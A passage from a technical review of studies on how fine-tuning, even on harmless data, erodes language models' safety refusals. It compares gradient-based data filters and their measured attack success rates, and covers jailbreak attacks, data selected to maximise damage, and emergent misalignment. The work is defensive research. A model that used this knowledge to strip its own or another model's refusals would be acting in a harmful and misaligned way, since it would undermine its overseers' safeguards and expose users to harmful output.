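Whichever sign is right, the cosines of the high-norm and middle-norm groups in the table differ by at most about 20%, while the norms of the high and moderate groups in the Dolly audit differed by a factor of 4.3. If the groups' cosines with the safety gradient were also this similar, the norm would explain most of the difference between those two groups. But the reversion direction includes everything that changed during alignment, such as the model's chatty style, so it may have little to do with refusals.

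### Scores that use safe and harmful answers

A signed score measures whether an example's update points toward or away from safe behavior. The simplest is $-\langle g_{\text{safe}}, g_i\rangle$, which is positive if training on the example makes refusals less likely. Computing it requires a set of reference refusals, which a norm filter doesn't need.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, showed that the choice of reference matters. They began by comparing each training example's gradient with the gradients of harmful answers to ten harmful requests. A second version of the score also used safe answers to the same requests:

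$$s_i = \langle g_i,\, g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g_i,\, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

The researchers first scaled every gradient to the same magnitude, because examples with short answers otherwise dominated the ranking. To check the scores, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples from the top or bottom of each ranking and measured the attack success rate (ASR).

| Dataset and reference answers | ASR, highest scores | ASR, lowest scores |
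| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca, harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca, harmful and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly, harmful only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly, harmful and safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

With harmful answers as the only reference, the ranking was useless on Alpaca and backwards on Dolly. He and colleagues suspected confounding factors that the single comparison missed. The first-order formula suggests a more specific reason. Whether a model complies depends on how probable a harmful answer is *relative to* a refusal, and a step can make both less probable. If $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on the harmful answers, a step on example $i$ changes the gap between the two losses by

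$$\Delta(L_{\text{safe}} - L_{\text{harm}}) \approx \eta\,\big(\langle g_i,\, g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g_i,\, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle\big)$$

This is $\eta$ times the score with two references. The score with one reference leaves out half of the comparison.

The measured cosines fit this explanation. The gradients of random training examples had an average cosine of −0.04 with those of the harmful answers, so training on them should have made those answers slightly less probable. Yet 100 random Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to 13.0%, presumably because refusals lost even more probability.

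Choosing low-scoring examples does not guarantee safety. On Dolly, the lowest-scoring examples under the better score led to an ASR of 17.5%, compared with 8.2% for random examples, although results varied a great deal between runs. On GSM8K, the lowest-scoring examples were clearly safer, with an ASR of 19.4% against 41.0% for random examples. He and colleagues describe the resulting math accuracy as similar, at 19.2% and 21.0% respectively. But the model started at 18.4%, so it may have learned less from the safer examples. These accuracy differences are about as large as the variation between runs, and 100 examples are too few to settle the question.

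### A score that ignores gradient size

Wang and colleagues built their signed score from changes to a whole model's parameters. The danger direction is the change from supervised fine-tuning on unsafe answers, and they computed two versions from different datasets. The safety direction is the change from direct preference optimization on pairs that favor safe answers. To test these directions, they shifted the parameters of three models along each one. Both danger directions made all three models less safe. The safety direction made Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B safer but did not consistently improve Llama-2-7b-Chat, which was already very safe.

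For each weight matrix $m$, let $\Delta W_{i,m}$ be the change that one gradient step on example $i$ would make. The score is

$$s_i = \sum_m \Big[\cos\big(\Delta W_{i,m},\, V^{\text{danger}}_m\big) - \cos\big(\Delta W_{i,m},\, V^{\text{safe}}_m\big)\Big]$$

Because each term is a cosine, multiplying an example's gradient by ten leaves its score unchanged.

They then took five groups of 1,000 examples, spread from the highest scores to the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. If the score works well, ASR should fall steadily from the first group to the last. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly. It includes simplified versions of the score and a measure from Guan and colleagues, which adds the log of the squared gradient norm to the log of the answer's length.

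| Score | Group 1 (highest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 (lowest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full score | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Without normalization | 13.1% | 31.6% | 41.3% | 16.9% | 0.5% |
| Danger direction only | 68.4% | 21.3% | 5.8% | 16.4% | 3.8% |
| Safety direction only | 27.1% | 12.0% | 12.4% | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Gradient norm and answer length | 48.4% | 34.7% | 7.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |

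Without normalization (second row), the score ranked short answers first, with an average of 12 tokens in the first group, and the gap in ASR between the first and last groups shrank from 68.7 to 12.5 points. This is surprising because the first-order formula multiplies the cosine by the norm, so including the norm should have improved the prediction.

One possible reason is that a large gradient may not last. A model can learn to give a terse answer within a few steps, after which that example's gradient shrinks, but the score uses the initial norm for all ten passes over the data. Adam's rescaling also removes some of the effect of size. Because Wang and colleagues normalize each weight matrix separately, dropping the normalization changes the relative importance of the matrices as well as the examples. The comparison is therefore good evidence that initial gradient size can be misleading,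 but it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The full score also worked on the other models. ASR fell steadily in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction, and the average gap between the first and last groups was 49.9 points. For the measure based on norm and length, the average gap over the six combinations of model and dataset was only about 6 points, and in three of them ASR was higher in the last group than in the first. The gradient score of He and colleagues also depends on direction, but its average gap in this test was only about 7 points, so using direction is evidently not enough without a suitable reference. The description of the version tested here does not mention restricting the gradients to the first ten tokens, as the original method did.

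A reward model that rated only the text of each example had an average gap of 43.8 points, close to the full score's, but its ranking was steady in only one of six cases. Some of the riskiest examples in these supposedly harmless datasets may therefore be recognizable from their content.

Scores from one model partly transferred to others. After training on the Alpaca group that Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, Qwen3-8B had an ASR of 42.6%, compared with 1.6% for the lowest-scoring group. Qwen3-8B's scores also ranked Dolly examples correctly for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. But when Llama-3.1-8B trained on the group that Qwen3-8B scored as safest, its ASR was 28.0%, compared with 4.7% for the group its own scores rated safest.

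These results may be somewhat optimistic. The score works best when computed from a model whose safety is already sensitive to small changes, so its danger part uses a checkpoint from a pilot fine-tuning run. With less sensitive starting points, the gap on Qwen3-8B fell from 68.7 to 37.3 points. In three of the 12 settings, Wang and colleagues did not use the most sensitive checkpoint, which they say they did when that checkpoint failed to predict damage consistently. A company could discover that failure only by running the damaging fine-tuning it wants to avoid. The Qwen3-8B results in the table come from the most sensitive checkpoint, so they do not have this problem.

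### Drift before collapse

The same experiments show why the damage from fine-tuning can go unnoticed at first. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples with a small step size and tracked how far its parameters moved along the danger directions. They measured safety by a reward model's average rating of Qwen's answers, where higher is safer. As movement along the danger directions grew from 0 to about 6, the rating fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the rating dropped below 1. Movement along the safety direction stayed near zero throughout.

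Llama-2-7b-Chat followed the same two phases on both datasets. Llama-3.1-8B followed them on Dolly but declined more evenly on Alpaca. Larger datasets produced more drift and less safety. When the number of Alpaca examples rose from 3,000 to 50,000, Qwen3-8B's final drift increased from about 8 to 12 and its safety rating fell from 3.8 to −0.3.

One explanation for the late collapse is that the norm of the safety gradient grows as the model becomes less likely to refuse. If the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.99 and one other token the rest, the gradient with respect to the logits has a norm of about 0.014. At a probability of 0.5, the norm is about 0.71, so the same training example raises the refusal loss about 50 times as much, other things being equal. Early steps barely affect a firm refusal, but each one makes it slightly more vulnerable to the next.

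*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a different explanation, in which early updates can avoid the parameters that refusals depend on, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends later updates toward them. The damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training twice as long does 16 times the damage. If so, even a correct signed score computed before training can miss examples that become harmful later. However, an accelerating drift does not match the measurements on Qwen3-8B, where movement along the danger directions was fastest at the start. The curvature explanation could still be right if those directions miss the most sensitive parameters.

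The danger directions may not be specific to danger. They come from supervised fine-tuning, the same method used to train the models on Dolly and Alpaca, while the safety direction comes from a different method. So some of the drift may be movement that any supervised fine-tuning causes. Moving a model along the danger direction makes it less safe, but so does ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. A third direction, from supervised fine-tuning on harmless answers, would show how much of the drift is general.

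In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that the parts of parameter space that strengthen safe behavior in five Llama and Qwen models also strengthen useful behavior. If so, a signed score cannot cleanly separate updates that damage refusals from updates that teach the task.

### Filtering a dataset of a million examples

Computing signed scores for a large dataset is expensive. A model with 0.6 billion parameters produces 0.6 billion gradient entries per example, and storing them for a million examples at two bytes each would take more than a petabyte. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made this practical for Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. They used Qwen3 0.6B to compute the gradients and compressed them as follows:

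1. Run backpropagation only through the last four of the model's transformer blocks (its repeated groups of layers).
2. For each weight matrix in those blocks, the gradient is a sum of products of two vectors, one pair per token. Use fixed random matrices to shorten each vector to 32 numbers, which reduces the gradient to a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 numbers. On average, this preserves inner products.
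3. Approximate the grid by the product of two vectors, $u$ and $v$, with 32 numbers each. Only 64 numbers per matrix remain.
4. Compare two examples by multiplying $u\cdot u'$ by $v\cdot v'$ for each matrix and adding up the results.

Processing the whole dataset took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Reddy and colleagues then compared each example with 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, grouped into clusters. They removed the 20% of examples most aligned with those answers and called the remaining data SafeTulu.

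Four models were trained on SafeTulu and on several alternatives, three times each. One alternative removed a random 20% of the examples, another removed the 20% that a language model judged least safe from their text, and a third used the two-reference score of He and colleagues. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) under GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimized string of characters to each harmful request.

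| Model | All data | Random removal | Text judge | Two references | SafeTulu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest ASR on every model. The reduction of "up to 22%" that Reddy and colleagues report is the relative fall from 47.7% to 37.0% on Qwen3. The relative reduction on the 8B model was larger, at 40%, but that is only 4.7 points, and random removal alone lowered ASR by 2 points. SafeTulu's 1.7-point lead over the text judge on that model is less than twice its standard error. SafeTulu also had the lowest ASR under ActorBreaker, an attack that works up to the harmful request through a series of innocent-looking questions. The improvements under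 this attack were smaller, between 3.0 and 6.7 points.

The filter did little harm to the models' capabilities. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a broad knowledge test rose from 29.3 to 31.6, and its accuracy on grade-school math fell from 68.5% to 67.5%. Qwen3's average score on an instruction-following test rose from 37.2 to 46.1, but removing examples at random raised it to 45.2, so little of that gain came from using gradients to choose which examples to remove. The models also did not become safer by refusing everything. Llama 3.1 8B refused 66.5% of harmless requests that only look harmful, down slightly from 68.6%.

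This experiment does not measure safety drift directly. Reddy and colleagues do not report the attack success rate before fine-tuning, and Tulu 3 contains refusals, so training on it may strengthen safety behaviors as well as erode them.

The filter probably removed some protective examples. It discarded 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 that address harmful requests, and one of the published examples of removed data is a plain refusal. Such mistakes are likely when unsafe answers are the only reference, because a refusal may resemble an unsafe answer on the same subject. Removing more data eventually undid the gain on Llama 3.2 1B, where ASR fell from 38.0% to 30.3% as the removed share rose to 20%, then climbed to 39.0% at 40%.

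The two-reference score did worse here, even though a second reference should help. This doesn't settle whether a second reference helps, because the two-reference method compared each example with one average harmful gradient and one average safe gradient, while SafeTulu used many clusters. As printed, the SafeTulu score is also an inner product, which would favor large gradients, though Reddy and colleagues describe it as equivalent to cosine similarity after normalization.

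Among harmless data, the filter removed 7.9% of NuminaMath, which contains more advanced problems, but 19.4% of a set based on grade-school problems. The text judge removed between 15% and 16% of each. Within NuminaMath, the examples the filter removed contained Python error messages 1.7 times as often as those it kept. In another part of the dataset, it removed simple programming tasks disproportionately often. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a general habit of complying, but stress that they have not tested this. Answer length cannot fully explain the removals, because removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the dataset's 11 main parts.

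A separate test on emergent misalignment shows how much a signed score can depend on the model that computes it. In emergent misalignment, narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Reddy and colleagues checked how often an insecure-code example aligned more closely with such harmful answers than a secure one did. A Mistral model's gradients ranked the pair correctly 43.1% of the time before it trained on insecure code, slightly worse than chance, and 86.5% afterward. For a Qwen model, the figure rose from 55.2% to 60.4%. When the misaligned Qwen model scored the examples against Mistral's harmful answers, it ranked them correctly only 24.7% of the time.

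*Concept Influence* (2026) found more consistent results with related scores. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced unwanted traits in every setting the paper tested. But simpler projection-based scores sometimes failed on data far from the behavior under test, including GSM8K.

### Separating direction from size

Unlike the norm, the direction of an example's gradient distinguishes examples that strengthen refusals from those that weaken them, and it can identify a harmful example even when the gradient is small. The best evidence that this matters in practice is the ranking by Wang and colleagues, in which a score that ignored gradient size predicted attack success rate far better than one that included it.

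No study here varies either the direction or the norm of an example's gradient while holding the other fixed. The gradient clipping test by Bach and colleagues left the relative sizes of the examples' gradients unchanged, and their comparison of high and moderate norms did not match the groups by cosine. Wang and colleagues did not match their groups by norm.

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) comes closer, because it changes the direction of an update with little effect on its length. Whenever the task gradient $g$ has a negative cosine with the safety gradient, the method subtracts the conflicting part:

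$$g' = g - \frac{\langle g,\, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

Subtracting the part of the training gradient that opposes the safety gradient leaves a new gradient at right angles to the safety gradient, so the first-order damage is zero. At a cosine of −0.3, the subtraction shortens the gradient by less than 5%. In a run where a quarter of the training examples were harmful, the cosine was negative throughout, and the method kept the model safe while ordinary training did not. A reduction in length that small could hardly explain the difference. But harmful examples probably conflict with refusals much more strongly than a company's customer-service data would. For harmless data, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it.

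A cleaner test would make two comparisons, each between models trained after removing equal-sized groups of examples from the same harmless dataset. In the first, the removed groups would have the same norms and answer lengths but different signed scores. In the second, they would have the same signed scores and answer lengths but different norms. The test would require training a model on each version of the remaining data because, as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes, estimates of an example's influence can correspond only weakly to the effect of actually removing it. If ASR differed only in the first comparison, the company could remove the examples whose gradients point against refusals and keep its other hard examples. If ASR differed only in the second, a norm filter would be enough, and the company would not need reference answers.

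## Why refusals can weaken on easy data too

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on 100 random harmless examples, and both models then answered most of the harmful requests in the test. This is the strongest evidence against the assumption behind norm filters and signed scores, that a company can protect a model's refusals by leaving out the right examples.

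### One hundred random examples

Guo and colleagues started from three versions of each model: the public version and two that they had trained further on refusals, one with 256 examples and one with about 10,000. They then fine-tuned all the parameters in five passes over the 100 harmless examples, which took only 25 updates at 20 examples per batch. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests from Qi and colleagues (2023), as judged by GPT-4o mini.

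| Starting model | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, public | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, public | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

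To test whether conflicting examples caused the damage, they ranked the Alpaca examples by conflict in two ways and trained LLaMA on the 100 least conflicting examples from each ranking. One ranking compares the direction of an example's gradient with the gradients of harmful answers. The other, from Guan and colleagues, uses gradient norm and answer length.

| Starting model | Random 100 | Lowest 100 by direction | Lowest 100 by norm and length |
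| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra refusals | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra refusals | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

They conclude from this comparison that the damage does not require gradient conflict. They also write that the highest-ranked examples do comparable damage, but their table includes only the lowest-ranked and random examples, so it doesn't show how much worse the highest-ranked ones would be.

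The low-ranked examples may not have been the safest ones available. The direction ranking uses only harmful answers as its reference, an approach that had failed on Alpaca until He and colleagues added safe answers as a second reference. The other ranking, based on norm and length, had predicted ASR poorly in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. The experiment therefore shows that random harmless data can destroy refusals and that these two weak filters do not prevent it, though a better signed score might have helped.

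The training also damaged much more than refusals. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%, the public LLaMA fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues call the loss of general ability mild, which is hard to accept for LLaMA but fairer for Qwen. Qwen's score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% after 100 examples while its ASR rose by 56 points, so general damage cannot fully explain the weaker refusals.

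### Refusals and the late layers

Guo and colleagues think that the model still recognizes a harmful request after fine-tuning, but that its late layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. Their first argument uses the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the probability of a refusal responds to small parameter changes. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of refusal $i$, the version they estimate is

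$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top \qquad\text{so that}\qquad v^\top F v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \langle g_i, v\rangle^2$$

for any direction $v$ of length one. The second expression is large if a small step along $v$ changes many refusals a great deal. The largest eigenvalue of $F$ is its value in the most sensitive direction.

They computed a separate matrix for each weight matrix, using 100 refusals. In the baseline model, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity across the top 64 directions, compared with 27% for science questions. Refusals therefore depend on relatively few directions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix was 11.2 times its baseline value for refusals and 1.2 times its baseline value for science questions.

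That increase could be a result of weaker refusals rather than their cause, because the gradient of a refusal grows as the refusal becomes less probable, and the Fisher matrix squares the gradient. But the same effect should raise the eigenvalues in every layer, yet they fell in the middle layers. This difference between layers is better evidence for the late-layer account than the factor of 11.

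Their second argument comes from activation patching. They gave the same harmful request to the aligned model and the fine-tuned one, copied the aligned model's internal state after one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let that model finish the computation. They copied the state only at the position where the answer begins. The refusal margin $m$ is the highest score among a set of refusal tokens minus the highest among a set of compliance tokens, and the effect of the copy is

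$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m_{\text{aligned}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin, but the result would be close to 100% wherever in the network the damage had occurred. After the final layer, a model only rescales its state and converts it into token scores, so copying that state copies almost the entire prediction.

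Copies from earlier layers restored less, which is more informative. The fine-tuned model's later layers can evidently turn a safe internal state into a compliant answer. But those layers also use the states at the request's other positions, which still came from the fine-tuned model, so some of the damage may be in earlier layers.

### Recovery from a few refusals

Ten safety examples brought ASR back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Training on ten examples for five passes in batches of eight takes about ten updates. Guo and colleagues also started every answer with "I'm sorry", without further training, which lowered ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% for the LLaMA model with 256 extra refusals and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one with 10,000.

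They infer that fine-tuning leaves the knowledge behind refusals intact. After the 5,000-example run, 50 safety examples restored LLaMA's refusals, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed between 28% and 33%. This contrast supports their inference, since one would not expect refusals to return so easily if fine-tuning had erased both kinds of knowledge.

A simpler explanation is that refusing is easy to teach. Ten refusals might teach a badly damaged model to refuse almost everything, which would also give an ASR of 0%. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests. Their ability tests would probably not reveal excessive refusal, because such tests usually compare the probabilities of fixed answer options without having the model write a reply. A company that repairs a model this way should check that it still answers customers'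 harmless requests.

### The edge of the safety basin

If refusals depend on few directions in parameter space, most parameter changes should barely move the model along those directions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues calculate that a random direction in a space of $n$ parameters has, on average, $d/n$ of its squared length along any fixed set of $d$ perpendicular directions. For 100 directions in a model with 8 billion parameters, that is one part in 80 million.

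Peng and colleagues found that random changes are indeed harmless up to the edge of the safety basin, which *AsFT* (2025) defines formally. Choose two random directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and let $S$ be the ASR. The basin is the set of all pairs $(\alpha, \beta)$, within chosen limits, for which

$$S(\theta + \alpha d_1 + \beta d_2) \le S_{\text{threshold}}$$

Inside the basin, ASR stays about as low as in the aligned model. At the edge it rises almost all at once, whereas scores on knowledge tests change gradually. In one example, Peng and colleagues shifted the weights of every layer of Llama-2-7b-Chat by a quarter of that layer's norm. The model produced a fluent explanation of how to create and distribute computer viruses when shifted in one direction, but still refused when shifted in the opposite direction. With a shift of half the norm, it produced gibberish in both directions, which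 their keyword test would count as a successful attack because it contains no refusal.

The way ASR was measured may make the transition look more abrupt than it is. The experiments always used the model's most probable next token, so a refusal turns into an answer exactly when the refusal margin reaches zero. If most requests have similar margins, a smooth decline in the margin produces a sudden jump in ASR. A company that tests only ASR would see little warning before the jump.

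Ordinary fine-tuning can reach the edge with a much smaller change in the weights than a random direction requires. Adam moves each parameter by at most roughly the step size per update, so the 25 updates by Guo and colleagues, at a step size of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, moved no parameter by much more than 0.00125. That is about 6% of a typical weight, if a typical weight is about 0.02 in size. Guo and colleagues used different models from Peng and colleagues, so the comparison is rough. Still, training on harmless data evidently moves a model in a direction that is far from random with respect to refusals.

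Peng and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful examples and did not test harmless data. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7b-Chat had an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.4%. When they added 100 safe examples to the harmful ones, the model stayed inside the basin and its ASR was 0.2%. The basin describes where refusals fail, but it does not explain why harmless examples would push a model toward the edge.

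### A pull toward pretrained behavior

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that aligned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting a token well also allows a shorter code for it. Their theorem considers a large pretraining dataset $D_1$, a small alignment dataset $D_2$ and a still smaller new dataset. As the new dataset grows, the model fits both older ones less well, and the loss of fit is inversely proportional to their size:

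$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the increase in KL divergence between the model's predictions and the dataset. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data would worsen 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs connected end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force.

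The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, with a particular statistical distribution of texts in each. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model trains only on the new data. The older datasets can then influence it only through the parameters it learned from them, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

Their experiments test the idea more directly. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones and vice versa. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's outputs gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster. Larger models and models with more pretraining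 data also declined faster at first.

All the data in that second test opposed the earlier safety training, so the test is weak evidence about harmless data. Guo and colleagues' results allow a rough check. If elasticity explains the damage, refusals should weaken more in models with more safety training. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the version with 256 extra refusals ended with a higher ASR than the public version, despite starting from 0%. But the version with 10,000 extra refusals always ended with a lower ASR than the one with 256, which is the opposite of what elasticity predicts.

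The MMLU results are also a problem for elasticity. General knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, the stiff spring in the analogy, so it should hardly change. In LLaMA, fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples nearly eliminated it. Bach and colleagues report evidence that high-gradient examples bring a model's predictions closer to those of the pretrained model. This fits elasticity better, but it could also reflect a larger change in the same direction.

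### How curvature can bend training toward refusals

The curvature explanation by Springer and colleagues doesn't depend on the size of the pretraining data. A case with two parameters shows how later gradients can affect refusals even if the first one does not. Suppose $x$ has no effect on refusals, $y$ does, both start at zero, and the task loss is

$$L = -x + c\,xy$$

At the start, the gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so training changes only $x$. After a short time $t$, $x$ has grown to about $t$. The gradient for $y$ is $cx$, which is now about $ct$, so $y$ starts to move too and reaches about $-ct^2/2$. If the refusal loss rises by $\frac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$, the damage is

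$$\frac{\lambda c^2 t^4}{8}$$

This is the fourth-power growth that Springer and colleagues predict. The same calculation for a whole model uses the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the task loss:

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g$$

Springer and colleagues' Alignment Instability Condition holds when refusals depend strongly on a few directions, the initial gradient $g$ has almost no component in those directions, and $Hg$ does have one.

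Their proof also assumes that the aligned model already gives the best possible refusals. In that case the safety gradient is zero, and so is the first-order effect of every training example on refusals. Real models have a small but nonzero safety gradient, so the ordinary first-order effect can dominate early in training. The proof as printed also allows an error proportional to $t^3$, which for small $t$ is larger than the $t^4$ damage it is supposed to establish. At $t = 0.1$, $t^3$ is 0.001 and $t^4$ is 0.0001. The growth law holds in the two-parameter case, but the proof does not establish it for language models in general.

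The experiments do not test the central step, in which curvature moves harmful updates into sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues found that a few directions dominate the Fisher matrix for safe answers. They also multiplied each model's actual parameter change by this matrix to get an overlap score, and under full fine-tuning the score was higher for most of the datasets that did more damage. This shows that harmful updates end up in sensitive directions, but showing that curvature moved them there would have meant measuring the component of $Hg$, which required too much computation. The score also did not distinguish the most damaging set of Alpaca examples from harmless data, or track harm clearly under LoRA.

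The runs by Guo and colleagues do not show the predicted growth either. LLaMA's refusals had already collapsed after 25 updates, and training for about 1,250 updates made little further difference. The fourth-power law covers only early training, so testing it would require measurements within the first 25 updates.

### LoRA, step size and batch size

The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA affected the attack success rate (ASR) more than either ranking of examples did. The table shows Guo and colleagues' results for the public models and Alpaca data.

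| Model and method | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA, full | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| LLaMA, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, full | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples gave a slightly lower attack success rate than fine-tuning on 100. The same happened in three of the four models with extra refusals. Longer training may have damaged the models so badly that some of their answers were no longer useful enough to count as harmful. With LoRA, LLaMA kept most of its general knowledge but still lost many of its refusals after 5,000 examples.

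The LoRA runs also used a step size four times as large, and batches of 32 instead of 20 meant they made somewhat fewer updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of LoRA. LoRA normally starts with one of its added matrices at zero, which keeps the first changes to the model small. After 100 examples, the LoRA models may have stayed safe partly because they had learned very little. Guo and colleagues do not report how well either method learned the training data, so readers can't compare the methods at equal task loss.

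Springer and colleagues used the same step size for both methods, but trained for three passes over the data with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the harmfulness of answers to AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The selected Alpaca examples are 100 that He and colleagues had found especially damaging to Llama-2-7b-Chat.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full |
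| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 random Alpaca | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 selected Alpaca | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 random grade-school math | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

LoRA protected LLaMA well but Qwen hardly at all, so it is not a general safeguard.

The last column is also the best counterexample to the claim that random data do about as much damage as selected data. Full fine-tuning of LLaMA-3.2-3B used the same step size and number of updates (25) as Guo and colleagues, yet random Alpaca examples raised its harmfulness score only to 1.76. If every answer scored either 1 or 5, 19% of answers would be fully harmful, compared with 68% after training on the selected examples. The model was smaller than theirs and saw each example once instead of five times, and either difference could matter.

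Step size has a strong effect of its own, which Wang and colleagues found by cutting it from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for Qwen3-8B. Guo and colleagues used the larger value for full fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that smaller batches also tend to do more harm. One reason is that smaller batches produce more updates from the same data. Five passes over 100 examples take 25 updates with batches of 20 but 125 with batches of 4, and Adam's updates do not shrink just because the batch is smaller. Guo and colleagues cite *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-Tuning*, by Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), for the broader view that aggressive training settings cause much of the loss of safety.

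### Two very different results from the same data

Bach and colleagues also trained LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on random Dolly examples. They used 30 times as many examples as Guo and colleagues, but the models lost far fewer of their refusals.

| | 100-example experiment | 3,000-example experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes over the data | 5 | 3 |
| Updates | 25 | About 280, if batches had 32 examples |
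| Step size | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Parameters trained | All | Not specified |
| Harmful requests | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | Llama Guard 3 |
| ASR, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 66.9% | 9.8% |
| ASR, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.6% | 12.7% |

The amount of data can't explain the gap, since the experiment with more data did less damage. Its smaller step size probably limited the damage, but over 280 updates Adam could still have moved each parameter over four times as far as in the 100-example experiment. Five passes over the same 100 examples may push a model more consistently in one direction than three passes over 3,000 varied ones, though neither experiment tests this.

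The update method is a likelier explanation. Bach and colleagues specify LoRA for their four-task experiment. If they also used LoRA here, their results are close to what Guo and colleagues found with LoRA on Alpaca. The LLaMA result falls within Guo and colleagues' range of 2.4% to 44.8%, and the Qwen result is slightly above their range of 4.5% to 9.1%. The choice of harmful requests and judge probably matters too. On StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, the public LLaMA had an ASR of about 55% before any fine-tuning, compared with 6.2% on HEx-PHI.

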